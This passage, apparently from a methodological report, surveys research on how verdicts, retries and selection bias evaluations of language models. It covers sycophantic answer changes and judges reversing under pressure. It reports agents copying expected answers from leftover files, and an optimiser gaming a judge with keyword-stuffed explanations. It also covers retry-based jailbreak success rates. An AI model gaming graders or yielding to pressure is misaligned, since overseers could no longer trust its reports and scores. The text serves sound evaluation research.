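All four models did worse than the program. Claude corrected more wrong answers than guessing would have, but it also changed 2.7% of its right answers even though the oracle had just confirmed them. DeepSeek-R1 started at 0.948, so it had few errors to correct.

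Every model's second answers were still more accurate with a verdict than without one, by margins ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from "right" verdicts, which stopped models from abandoning correct answers. An evaluator who looks only at wrong answers that were corrected would miss that part of the gain.

Tao and colleagues also tested models without an oracle. When they showed a model its earlier answer and asked whether it agreed, the model changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. It could evidently detect some of its own errors, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. The second answers were about as good as those the model gave when it answered the question again without seeing its first attempt. Claude did slightly worse on this task, though it gained a little on a test of reasoning about time.

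People did better than the models with the same procedure. Non-expert annotators improved from 83% to 88% on MalAlgoQA without being told whether their answers were right or wrong. They also became more accurate when they reconsidered their ratings of 908 film reviews, whereas all five models became less accurate. Part of the models' decline came from the prompt, which asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. With a neutral prompt, they revised far less often and lost less accuracy, but still lost some.

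GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also lost 0.4 and 1.1 points of accuracy on MalAlgoQA when they reconsidered without a verdict. The oracle experiment included neither model, so the older models' repair rates may not apply to them. The results without an oracle are still a useful baseline, because if a target's answers improve after a verdict but not when the evaluator merely asks again, the improvement comes from the verdict.

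### Several rounds of verdicts

The same calculation can be repeated for any number of rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, call the share of right answers kept the confidence level, CL, and the share of wrong answers repaired the critique score, CS. Accuracy after round *t* is then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_t = \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\,\mathrm{CL} + (1-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1})\,\mathrm{CS}.$$

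If the two shares stay constant, accuracy approaches CS/(1 − CL + CS), whatever the starting point. A perfect verifier changes this, because the process stops as soon as an answer is right. No correct answer can then be lost, CL equals 1, and each round reduces the share of wrong answers by a factor of 1 − CS:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_t = 1-(1-\mathrm{CS})^t(1-\mathrm{Acc}_0).$$

Given enough rounds, this accuracy reaches 100% for any CS above zero, so the final score can be misleading. Mistral Large, for example, had a first accuracy of 0.750 and a repair rate of 0.171. If that rate held for ten rounds and the evaluator protected every right answer, accuracy would reach 96%, but the model would still answer only 75% of new questions correctly on the first try.

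Yang and colleagues assume that CS, the repair rate, is the same in every round, and they show the model only its latest answer, not the whole conversation. Probing sessions often violate these assumptions. With four options and a repair rate of one third, the formula therefore gives an accuracy of 50%, 67% and 78% after one, two and three verdicts, the same as for a guesser who avoids only its latest answer. A guesser who remembers every rejection reaches 100% after three.

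Real models can also do worse than the formula predicts, because they tend to repair the easiest errors first. Suppose Mistral Large could repair half of its errors, each with a 34.2% chance per round, and could never repair the rest. Its average repair rate in the first round would still be 17.1%, but its accuracy would never exceed 87.5%.

The formula matched the observed accuracy well in five-round tests with eight models and eight datasets. In most of these tests, Yang and colleagues asked the model the question again, with no outside feedback. They also simulated a perfect verifier by treating every answer after the first correct one as correct, and the prediction again matched the results. They did not test the formula with comments or hints from somebody else.

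### Correct answers as a stopping signal

The perfect verifier was a large part of an early dispute about whether language models can correct their own reasoning. In 2023, papers on two prompting methods, RCI and Reflexion, reported substantial gains when models reviewed and revised their answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced these gains to the use of correct labels, the known answers to the test questions.

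They had each model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version of the experiment, the software compared every answer with the label and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

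| Model and test | First answer | With labels | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The labels never appeared in the model's input. They improved the score because the software stopped asking the model to review its answer once the answer was right, so the model could not change it to a wrong one. Without labels, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8 to 38.1 in the first round, so it must have abandoned nearly half of its correct answers, and more if it corrected any wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to look for problems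 pushes it towards one of those options.

Random guessing could have produced most of the gain from the labels. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so after a wrong first answer, two different guesses among the remaining four would include the right one half the time. A program that kept GPT-3.5's correct first answers and guessed up to twice on the rest would score 87.9%, 1.8 points below GPT-3.5 with labels.

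Huang and colleagues conclude that such results show the performance of an oracle and not a model's ability to correct itself. An evaluator who keeps asking until the expected answer appears is using the same stopping signal. This can inflate the reported result even if the evaluator never writes "right" or "wrong".

### How well models use feedback

Models often make poor use of the information in an evaluator's reply. Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to one or two options that the evaluator had already rejected. The researchers had expected that a model might work through the options until it hit the right one. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, Llama-4-Maverick reached about 86% when told only "right" or "wrong" after each try. Crossing off the rejected options would have given it 100% by the fourth try.

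Detailed comments did not remove the problem. Accuracy rose for two to four rounds and then levelled off, even though the experiment kept every correct answer and the formula for a perfect verifier predicts that accuracy would keep rising to 100%. After ten rounds on AIME, even the best models were 15–25% below what they could have achieved by taking in all the feedback. Among the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved, a classifier attributed 63–100% of the failures on each test to the model not taking in clear, accurate feedback.

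Jiang and colleagues recovered some of this information by having the model generate 25 answers at a time and discarding any that the evaluator had already rejected. Accuracy improved because the software kept track of the rejections, which the model had failed to do. An automated questioner with a similar filter could extract more information from the same verdicts than a person typing "wrong".

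More recent models have the same weakness on hard problems. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, paired models with a teacher who knew the solution but was told not to reveal it. GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models made only limited gains over several rounds of comments. In one conversation about a differential equation, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated exactly the same wrong answer after each of two specific corrections. Two automatic checks flagged the teacher for giving away the solution in only 0.3% of cases, so outright disclosure cannot explain much of the improvement, though partial hints could.

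With small models, feedback can be useless or even harmful. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested code-writing models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no statistically detectable advantage of genuine error reports over placebo feedback at any size. Showing the two smaller models their own failed program lowered their success rate by 6 to 7 points compared with starting again from the original problem.

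In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) investigated why this happens in even smaller agents, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The agents used software tools in a simulated office. After the experiment recorded a failed tool call and its error message in their conversation, the average probability of the failed call, among four possible next calls, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The agents' most likely output was an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

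Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the wording of the call from the report of its failure. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. A written instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Similarly, when a questioner rejects a candidate by name, that candidate may become more likely in the next answer, at least with a very small model. Larger models in the same family were less affected, and Gumaan cautions against extending the trend to models far beyond the range tested.

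Feedback worked well in other experiments. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions of flawed answers made with and without written feedback. When the flaws were artificial, feedback raised a large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and a small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The comparison without feedback is essential because the large model could fix most of the problems by itself.

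A bare "right" or "wrong" is more useful to a model that can work out where it made its mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models reason in separate steps. When an oracle rejected the final answer, the model identified its first faulty step and resumed from just before it. This improved results by 20–40% across several reasoning tests. The model learned from the oracle only that its answer was wrong and had to find the error itself, so such a gain is partly evidence of the model's own ability.

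The same series of replies can therefore help one target, leave another unchanged and make a third worse. A ranking of models after feedback reflects both what they know and how well they use the evaluator's help. Training can also make a model that resists feedback more responsive to it, and so more exposed to leakage. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematical conversations with a teacher, and its score on linguistic puzzles with feedback rose from 42% to 56%. They note that such training might also make a model more sycophantic, in which case it might follow a mistaken evaluator as readily as a knowledgeable one.

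## How earlier answers and verdicts push later ones

A target can change its answer even when nobody has told it anything about the truth. In the invented session, the target's initial denial and the questioner's two rejections could each have influenced the final answer in either direction. An experimenter can measure such influences by changing one earlier message, keeping everything else the same and comparing what the model does next.

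### The model's own answers

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) changed a single word in an experiment on 22 open-weight models. These models, whose weights anyone can download, had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The experiment covered 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and lawyers, with six yes/no questions about each. Pairing every question with every other one about the same subject, in both orders, gave 3,600 pairs.

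For the pair "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?", Armstrong writes the model's answer to the first question, using "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in the other. The model then answers the second question in both copies. Because the copies differ only in that word, any difference in the second answer comes from it.

Armstrong measures the second answer in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of about 1, and 27% about −1. For a yes/no answer this amounts to

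$$\ell = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

The coupling of two questions, κ, is the difference that the forced first answer makes to the log-odds of the second:

$$\kappa = \ell_{\text{after Yes}} - \ell_{\text{after No}}.$$

If the model has a 50% probability of saying that chess is mainly a hobby after the forced "No" and a 73% probability after the forced "Yes", the coupling, or difference in log-odds, is about 1. Using log-odds also helps detect pressure on answers the model is almost sure of. A coupling of 1 would raise a probability of 99% only to 99.6%, which is easy to miss when counting answers.

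In 21 of the 22 models, the forced answer changed the probability of a second "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the change was 71 points.

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a forced "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely in more than half of the pairs. Some of this could be ordinary consistency, since someone who has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But consistency is a poor explanation for the results of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which changed with the system message. A first "Yes" favoured a second in 12% of pairs when the message asked the model to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and in 81% when it asked the model to be a helpful assistant.

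Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. At each layer, the activations for a word fragment form a point in a space with many dimensions. Armstrong subtracted the point for the forced "No" from the point for the forced "Yes" to get a direction, and averaged these directions over many questions. Armstrong then set each point's position along the average direction to a fixed typical value, through a band of layers. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left 75–106% of it in the instruction-tuned models.

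Most of the influence passes through one general signal that the earlier answer was "yes" or "no", whatever the question was about. Removing the signal is an imperfect remedy because the signal also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. Even after a gentler version of the removal, Qwen3-1.7B gave the same answer as before to only 60% of questions asked on their own.

Armstrong inserted the first answers, and the questions asked for short opinions. In a real session, the target chooses its own first answer, which may reflect something true about it. Later answers will then agree with the first partly because they have the same source and partly because the first answer influences them, and a questioner can't separate these effects from the transcript alone. Questioners should therefore not count compatible answers from one conversation as separate confirmations.

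A question can shift a model's activations before the model starts to reply. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes to read four states, including wellbeing and interest, from the activations of eight models during ordinary conversations. They then asked each model to rate the state from 0 to 9. The probe reading after the rating question differed from the reading after the user's next ordinary message by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply moved the reading just as far, even though the question didn't mention an inner state.

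The ratings followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. Where rating and reading were positively related, the reading taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings, while the one taken before it explained 2.0%. So an interviewer who asks a model how it feels may mostly be recording a state the question helped produce.

### A long run of judgements

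Automated judges often score many items in one conversation, which saves money but leaves every earlier decision in the input. *AMEL* ("accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"; Sid-Ali, 2026) tested how those earlier decisions affect the next one. Eleven models answered yes/no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals, such as whether some code was ready for use. Each item appeared both on its own and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges about other items, in which the answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The experiment repeated each condition ten times, for a total of 75,898 model calls.

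Sid-Ali's bias score is the probability of a target answer after the history minus its probability in a fresh context. The target answer is "yes" when the history is mostly "yes", and "no" for the other two kinds of history:

| Earlier answers | Target answer | Average bias score | Change according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "No" | −0.107 | "No" became less likely |
| Evenly split | "No" | −0.097 | "No" became less likely |
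| Mostly "yes" | "Yes" | +0.049 | "Yes" became more likely |

Under the formula, all three kinds of history made "yes" more likely than it was in a fresh context. Sid-Ali instead reads the negative scores as a pull towards "no", even from balanced histories, and concludes that models follow the prevailing answer. The paper's examples also fit the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" ten times out of ten in a fresh context, but approved it ten times out of ten after a mostly negative history. In a separate test on code, Sid-Ali read the model's probabilities directly, and both kinds of lopsided history raised the probability of "yes" above its starting point of 0.13.

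The experiment is therefore good evidence that a history changes judgements, but it does not show that a series of rejections makes the next rejection more likely. Contrast might partly explain the result, since a rude comment can look mild after comments that clearly deserved rejection. But it would not explain why a history of approvals also made "yes" more likely.

The size of the shift does not depend on this dispute. Ignoring direction, the average change per item was 16.6 percentage points after a history of mostly "no" and 10.2 after mostly "yes", though some of this is random variation between small sets of repetitions. The shift was about the same after 5 exchanges as after 50. It was larger where the model was unsure, and these borderline cases are usually the ones an evaluator most needs a judge for. The average score was −0.127 for items on which the model's answers varied most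 in a fresh context, and −0.041 for items it always answered the same way.

Sid-Ali also placed five mostly negative exchanges at the start or end of a 50-exchange conversation, or spread them through it, and found nearly the same shift each time. The paper concludes that five such exchanges are enough to cause the shift, wherever they appear. But the other 45 exchanges were balanced, and a balanced history had almost as large an effect in the main experiment, so the five may have contributed little.

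In a further test, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, so the history consisted of their own decisions. The average score differed from the fresh-context results by only 0.015 when the items ran from good to bad, but by 0.116 when good and bad items alternated. Sid-Ali recommends alternating them because rejections then did not become more frequent during the conversation. However, the items in the good-to-bad order were getting worse, so a sound judge would also reject more of them towards the end.

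### When the questioner disagrees

An objection puts more direct pressure on an answer. A model's tendency to give way is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing users at the expense of accuracy. Changing an answer after an objection is not always sycophantic, because the objection may contain a good argument. To separate the effect of the argument from that of the pressure, an experimenter can present the same argument without suggesting that the user holds it.

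*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes such an experiment with eight models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, and the experimenters kept the questions that another model had answered differently. They balanced the set so that the first answer was right about half the time. In one condition, a user replied with the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. In the other, the original model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and judged which answer was more accurate.

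Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often in conversation. These are the results for five of them when their first answer had been right:

| Model | Chose the wrong rival in conversation | Chose it in a side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |

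Llama-3.3-70B gave up 80.3% of its right answers after a rebuttal in conversation, but preferred the wrong answer in only 43.4% of side-by-side comparisons. So in at least 36.9% of these cases, the conversation led it to give up a right answer even though it could choose correctly when comparing the two. GPT-4o mini was the exception and did better in conversation.

The wording of an objection mattered more than its reasoning. When a user wrote "The answer should be C" without giving a reason, the models switched to that answer in 84.5% of cases on average. They switched in 56.1% of cases when the user gave a full argument, and in only 24.1% when the user formally asked them to assess the answer "C" without giving reasons.

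Models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so a switch is some evidence that the first answer was wrong. After the blunt assertion, they abandoned 92.9% of their wrong answers and 75.7% of their right ones, so a switch multiplies the odds that the first answer was wrong by only about 1.2. An evaluator who types "No, it's C" and sees the model agree has learned almost nothing about whether the model ever had a reason to say C. In the side-by-side comparison, the averages were 55.7% and 31.1%, a factor of 1.8.

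Repeated objections lower accuracy more than a single objection does. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) challenged three small models up to seven times on each question, using ready-made replies such as criticism of the answer or an appeal to what other people think. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B was 29% after one critical reply, 6% after three and 5% after seven. The last two scores are below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o-mini fell from 49% after one reply to 27% after seven.

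So pressure on one answer can keep building after several rounds, whereas Sid-Ali's histories about other items had their full effect within five exchanges. Liu and colleagues also tried warning the models not to agree with a statement just because a user had made it. After seven critical replies, Llama's accuracy was 4.7% with the warning and 5.1% without it.

As in the other experiments, uncertainty made the models more likely to change their answers. By the fourth objection, Claude Haiku was changing about half of its initially wrong answers, compared with about a tenth of its initially right ones. All three models are old and were not among the strongest even at the time. In the Claude results reported earlier, newer models resisted leading interviewers better, which is a reason to measure this weakness again in each target model.

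### Judges change their minds too

The same pressure can affect a language model's decisions when it acts as the judge. An evaluator who thinks a score is wrong can easily ask the judge to look again. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) studied this by having GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better chatbot answer in each of 100 pairs.

The judges changed 2 of 200 decisions when given the original prompt again, and none when neutrally asked to reconsider. Dutta and Moharir then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected. They expressed doubt, cited experts who disagreed, or offered reasons. The judges reversed 49% of their decisions overall and 74% when the challenge appealed to experts.

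These reversals mostly made the scores worse. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from them. Under the appeal to experts, the judges' agreement with people fell from 67% to 48%. The judges' stated confidence did not help identify which decisions they would reverse, since it was between 70 and 100 for every one. Disagreement between the two judges predicted reversals better. They reversed 75% of decisions on pairs where they had initially disagreed and 43% where they had agreed.

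In this test the challenge always opposed the judge, so a judge that reversed its decision could have been following the suggestion or just reacting to being questioned. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second version in which the challenge favoured an answer chosen independently of the judge's first decision, so about half of the challenges supported that decision. The judges reversed 19.4% of their decisions, but they ended up with the favoured answer in 49.4% of cases, slightly less often than after a neutral request (51.3%).

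Those figures imply that roughly 9% of decisions moved towards the favoured answer and 11% moved away from it. An obedient judge would have moved only towards it. The reversals look more like a reaction to being challenged, as if any renewed discussion meant the first decision was wrong.

The results of the two versions are not fully consistent. If judges reversed 49% of the decisions that a challenge opposed, the opposing half of the second version should alone have produced reversals in about 24% of all cases. The challenges must have been less effective there for some other reason, so the 49% is better read as a stress-test result than as a typical rate. Both versions still show that a judge can pass a repeatability check and then change its decision when somebody objects. An evaluator who queries only the scores that look wrong will tend to push the judge's results toward their own expectations.

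### Twenty questions without a secret

The experiments so far start from an answer that the model gave or that someone wrote for it. A session can also appear to uncover a hidden fact that did not exist when the questioning began. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes/no questions to identify it.

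In a guessing game, a person who plays fairly chooses an object before answering questions, but a chat model asked to "think of an object" may not choose one. It only has to produce answers that fit its earlier ones. If it has said that the object is alive but not an animal, the object could still be an oak or a rose, and nothing in the text favours either. Each new answer rules out more objects until the guesser names one that fits or gives up and asks what the object was.

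Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the model settled on an object beforehand. At the end of the game, the tester asks the model to reveal its object, then deletes the reply and has the model generate it again. If the model names a different object that fits the same answers, it had not settled on one. Naming the same object every time does not prove that it had, because the earlier answers may leave only one likely possibility. The researchers also note that a hidden record of the object would solve the problem.

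Some tests of the game do not require a secret. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model is told to choose a word from a list and then answers yes/no questions about it. It wins as long as no answer contradicts the earlier ones. This is a reasonable test of logical consistency, but a model could win every game without having chosen a word.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model keeps to one secret word. In hangman, one player picks a word and reveals where each correctly guessed letter belongs. A program played four turns against a model that was supposed to have picked the word. The experimenters then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, the program asked for the secret word. In each of the others, it asked whether the secret was a particular word. All five words fitted the game so far, and one was the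 word the model had revealed in the first branch. The model passed if it confirmed that word and rejected the other four.

The experiment also included a medical version, in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. Four open-weight models played 50 games of each kind under every condition:

| What the model could carry from turn to turn | Passed at hangman | Passed as the patient |
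|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and all its private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and a short private note, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

All four models write out reasoning before they answer, and they could have picked a word there. But chat software commonly discards that reasoning after each turn, so the word would be lost. Four existing memory systems for AI agents did no better than the plain conversation, with pass rates of 0–14% at hangman, because they were built to retrieve what had been said openly.

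In hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several incompatible words, so its "yes" to any one of them meant little. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied all five candidate words, including the one it had revealed in another branch. A questioner who tried only one word would have taken either model's answer at face value and been misled.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model with access only to the visible text cannot reliably play such a game. Suppose the letters so far allow both "table" and "cable", and the player guesses "t". The model must say yes if the secret is "table" and no if it is "cable". But the visible text is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to say yes in each. It therefore cannot answer reliably for both secrets, even by answering at random.

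The proof applies to secrets that the model has to choose during the game. A model that picked "table" in every game could play consistently without notes, because its weights would determine the choice. A habit acquired in training is likewise stored in the weights and is the same in every branch of a conversation. The proof therefore gives no reason to doubt that models have hidden habits, but it does show that a coherent series of answers is not evidence of a hidden habit.

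The invented session fits this pattern. All of the target's answers were compatible with a habit of softening criticism of companies. If the questioner's last suggestion had been a habit of shortening quotations or rounding figures, the answers would have fit that just as well.

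## How retries and selection carry feedback into the reported result

Starting every round in a fresh context removes the earlier candidates and verdicts from the target's input, but the questioner still remembers them. In symbols, the answer in round *t* is now a draw from

$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s, q_t), \qquad q_t = g(q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where *g* stands for whatever the questioner does to turn earlier results into the next prompt. The target sees a single message, but that message depends on everything the questioner has read so far.

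Suppose the questioner in the invented session had used three separate conversations. In the first, they ask the summarising model to describe its habits, and it answers that it tends to shorten long quotations. The questioner suspects a habit involving companies, so they count this as a miss and close the conversation. In the second, they ask how the model handles articles about businesses, and it mentions keeping a neutral tone, which seems close to what they suspect. In the third, they ask how it keeps its tone neutral when an article attacks a company. The model says it may choose milder words, and the questioner stops and saves the transcript.

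The questioner judged two answers by changing the prompt, though none of these conversations contains a rejection. They dropped the subject of quotations, then took the word "tone" from one answer and put it into the next question. In the saved conversation, the model still seems to volunteer a fact in reply to the first question anyone asked it. A questioner with a hunch about quotations would have followed up the first answer instead and might have saved an equally convincing transcript about quotations.

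Statisticians have a similar problem when they choose an analysis after looking at the data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes this as an implicit multiple-comparisons problem. The analyst reports one test as if it had been the only one, although different data would have led to a different test.

When the target is an agent, files can also carry information from one conversation to the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reviewed contracts in a workspace that still held results from earlier evaluation runs. The agents opened these files, found the expected answers and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without the files and the tools to read them, the score was 68.1%.

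### Stopping at the first success

If a behaviour has probability *p* in each independent try, the probability that it appears at least once in *K* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If a model shows a behaviour in 2% of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 tries is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. With 200 tries, it is 98%. A questioner who keeps retrying will therefore probably get a transcript of the behaviour, and it will look the same as one from a model that always behaves that way.

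Counting the tries helps, but if the questioner stops at the first success, dividing one by the number of tries still overestimates the success rate on average. For a true rate of 2%, this estimate averages about 8%, because a success on the first or second try gives an estimate of 100% or 50%.

Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a target never shows the behaviour but the judge wrongly reports it in 1% of answers, a questioner who allows up to 50 tries has about a 40% chance of a reported success. By Kaur's rule for weighing a success, the 50 tries reduce the weight of that report from a factor of 100 to about 2.5. Reading the transcript carefully can restore most of the lost evidence, since retrying doesn't make a false success more convincing to a second reader.

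Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attack methods on the 2023 model Llama 2 used different retry rules for each. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first method drew 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

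They also tested how much repetition achieves by itself. They sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study had tested 17 specialised methods on this model, also counting a request as successful if at least one of about 50 tries worked. The best method scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

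An average success rate per try is not enough to calculate the chance of at least one success. With an average of 2%, if every prompt has the same rate, 64% of prompts will succeed at least once in 50 tries. If instead 2% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the share stays at 2% however many times the questioner tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that over most of the range of sampling settings they tried, the average rate per try stayed at about 20%, while the share of prompts with at least one success rose considerably. Evaluators therefore need to record the results for each prompt separately.

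### Choosing the best result

A questioner can also finish every planned test and then report only the best result. Suppose they try 100 versions of a prompt on the same 50 items and publish the highest success rate. Each measured rate combines the version's true rate with some luck, and the top version probably had good luck. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on its average size:

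$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}.$$

*T* is the version the questioner chooses to report, $\phi_T$ is its measured score, and $\mu_T$ is its true score, meaning the average over endless repetitions with new items. The left side is the expected bias. On the right, *n* is the number of items behind each score, and σ describes how widely the result on one item can vary. For results between 0 and 1, such as 0 for failure and 1 for success, σ = 0.5 is always large enough.

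The remaining symbol, *I*, is the mutual information between the choice and the measured scores. It measures how strongly the choice depends on the scores, including their random errors. If the questioner picks a version before seeing any results, *I* is zero and so is the bias. If they choose among *m* versions, *I* is at most the natural logarithm of *m*. For 100 versions this is about 4.6, which gives

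$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{2\times 4.6}{50}} \approx 0.21.$$

The reported rate can thus be up to about 21 percentage points too high on average, and the real bias can come close to this limit. If all 100 versions have a true rate of 50% and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one's measured rate will be about 18 points too high. Testing each version on 500 items would lower the limit to 7 points.

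For rare behaviours, the bias is smaller in percentage points but can still be large relative to the true rate. If all 100 versions of a prompt have a true rate of 2%, the best will have about four successes in 50 on average. The questioner would then report a rate of 8% for a prompt that is no better than the other 99.

The number *m* includes every version the questioner might have reported, even those they would have written only if earlier results had been different, so it is hard to count when each prompt depends on the last. Counting the information the questioner receives is easier. If they test ten revisions on the same items and learn only whether each was better than the last, they receive at most ten bits, or 6.9 in the formula's natural-logarithm units, which limits the bias to 26 points. Detailed scores carry more information and so allow a larger bias.

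Errors can be much larger when questions build on earlier results than when all the questions are fixed in advance. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an example in which an analyst looks for features that predict a yes/no label. All the data are random, so no feature can predict the label better than chance, which is 50%. The analyst measures each feature, keeps those that scored above 50%, and lets them vote. On the same data, the vote appears to be right 55% of the time when there are a tenth as many features as records, and 67% when there are equal numbers of each. A questioner does something similar by testing many phrases on one set of items and combining those that seemed to help.

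The error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k}$ for *k* questions fixed in advance, but it can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ when questions depend on earlier answers. Going from 10 questions to 1,000 multiplies the error by about 1.7 in the first case and can multiply it by 10 in the second. These rates apply when the analyst receives exact scores from ordinary reused data. A holdout set designed for reuse can reduce the error.

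Selective reporting also affects public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models, and published only the best. In a simulation where variants had an average score of 1,200, testing 20 of them raised the highest score by about 50 points. A company that submitted a single, better model could rank lower.

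### When an AI revises the prompts

An automated questioner can repeat this process hundreds of times. It writes several prompts, and software sends each one to the target in a new conversation. A judge scores the answers. The software keeps the highest-scoring prompts and shows them to the questioner, sometimes with the judge's reasons, and the questioner writes new versions. The target never sees a score, but the scores determine which prompts it receives next.

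Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much luck accumulates in such a loop. Their models rewrote their own instructions for ordinary tasks, such as solving mathematics problems and sorting banking queries, rather than for attacks. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions, and the software adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used for selection. When the loop reused the same 16 questions for every decision, its final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

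Most rewrites after the first round made the instructions worse, but some still scored higher by chance. Suppose a rewrite lowers the true success rate by 5 points and the measurement has a standard deviation of 5 points. It will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of 2.6 points in those cases. A log of accepted rewrites would show steady progress while the instructions got worse.

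Testing on more items reduces the effect of luck but does not correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. A prompt's score is its true success rate plus the judge's error, and the software favours prompts for which either is high. If some wording regularly makes the judge report a false success, the score will stay high however often the test is repeated. Keeping the highest-scoring prompts exploits this mistake even if the questioner neither understands it nor intends to exploit it.

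Wahi saw this in a system where one model, the optimiser, rewrote the instructions for an AI contract reviewer to improve them. One judge compared the reviewer's explanations with those of human experts and gave too much weight to certain key terms. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer became no better at finding faults in contracts.

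Detailed feedback can make this problem worse. When Wahi's grader rejected a proposed change, the optimiser received the objections and tried again in the same conversation. Wahi notes that an optimiser can learn this way to satisfy the grader without improving the result. Revising a judge's instructions did not reliably fix the problem. In a separate project on rating code, four rounds of revisions failed to raise a judge's exact agreement with reference ratings above the original 46.3%, but making it give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%.

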